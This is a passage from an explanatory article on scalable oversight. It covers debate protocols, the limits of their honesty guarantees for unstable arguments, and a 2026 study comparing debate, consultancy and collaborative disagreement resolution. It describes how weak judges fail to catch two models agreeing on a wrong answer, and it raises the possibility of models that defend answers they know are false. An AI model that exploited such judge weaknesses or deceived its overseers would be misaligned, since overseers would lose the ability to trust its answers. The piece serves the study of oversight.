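An honest Alice can lose if her argument is correct but delicate. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If errors are independent, the conclusion is only 37% likely. Alice may be right about every claim, but to win she would have to convince a human judge that some probability should be 100% instead of 99%. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100 claims to be true, the same probabilities would make it almost certain. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the claims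 don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

The protocol rejects what it can't verify, which is sensible when accepting a false conclusion would be dangerous. But it could also reject many correct conclusions. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics also needed many steps, and that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step for the honest side to win. Nobody knows how many important questions have a stable argument. The guarantees are theorems about idealised debaters, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for trained models.

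The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Letting the systems settle it

If judges struggle to choose between two skilled opponents, the opponents could try to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult questions, mostly scientific, on which two different models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, the models looked for the crux, the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a much weaker model gave the final verdict.

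| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's speeches | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement together | 62.1% |

These judges did worse with debate than with two consultants who did not respond to each other, so arguing may have made the right answer harder to recognise. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate than with the collaborative method.

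The collaborative method seems to work without helping the judge check anything, though. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, in effect taking their word for it. If both models agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, such a judge has almost no chance of noticing.

Here the judge could also have learned something from the source, because the two speakers were different models. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions on average, so a judge who knew from their track records which model was better could, on average, have beaten the collaborative method by always choosing that model's answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, Claude was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for collaboration. But with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6, collaboration did better, at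 67.6% compared with 64.9% for Kimi.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for systems that might learn to deceive. Two honest models with different knowledge may do best by working together to find the point on which their disagreement depends. But when a model may be defending an answer it knows is false, a second model has more reason to expose the deception if its goal is to win than if its goal is to reach agreement.
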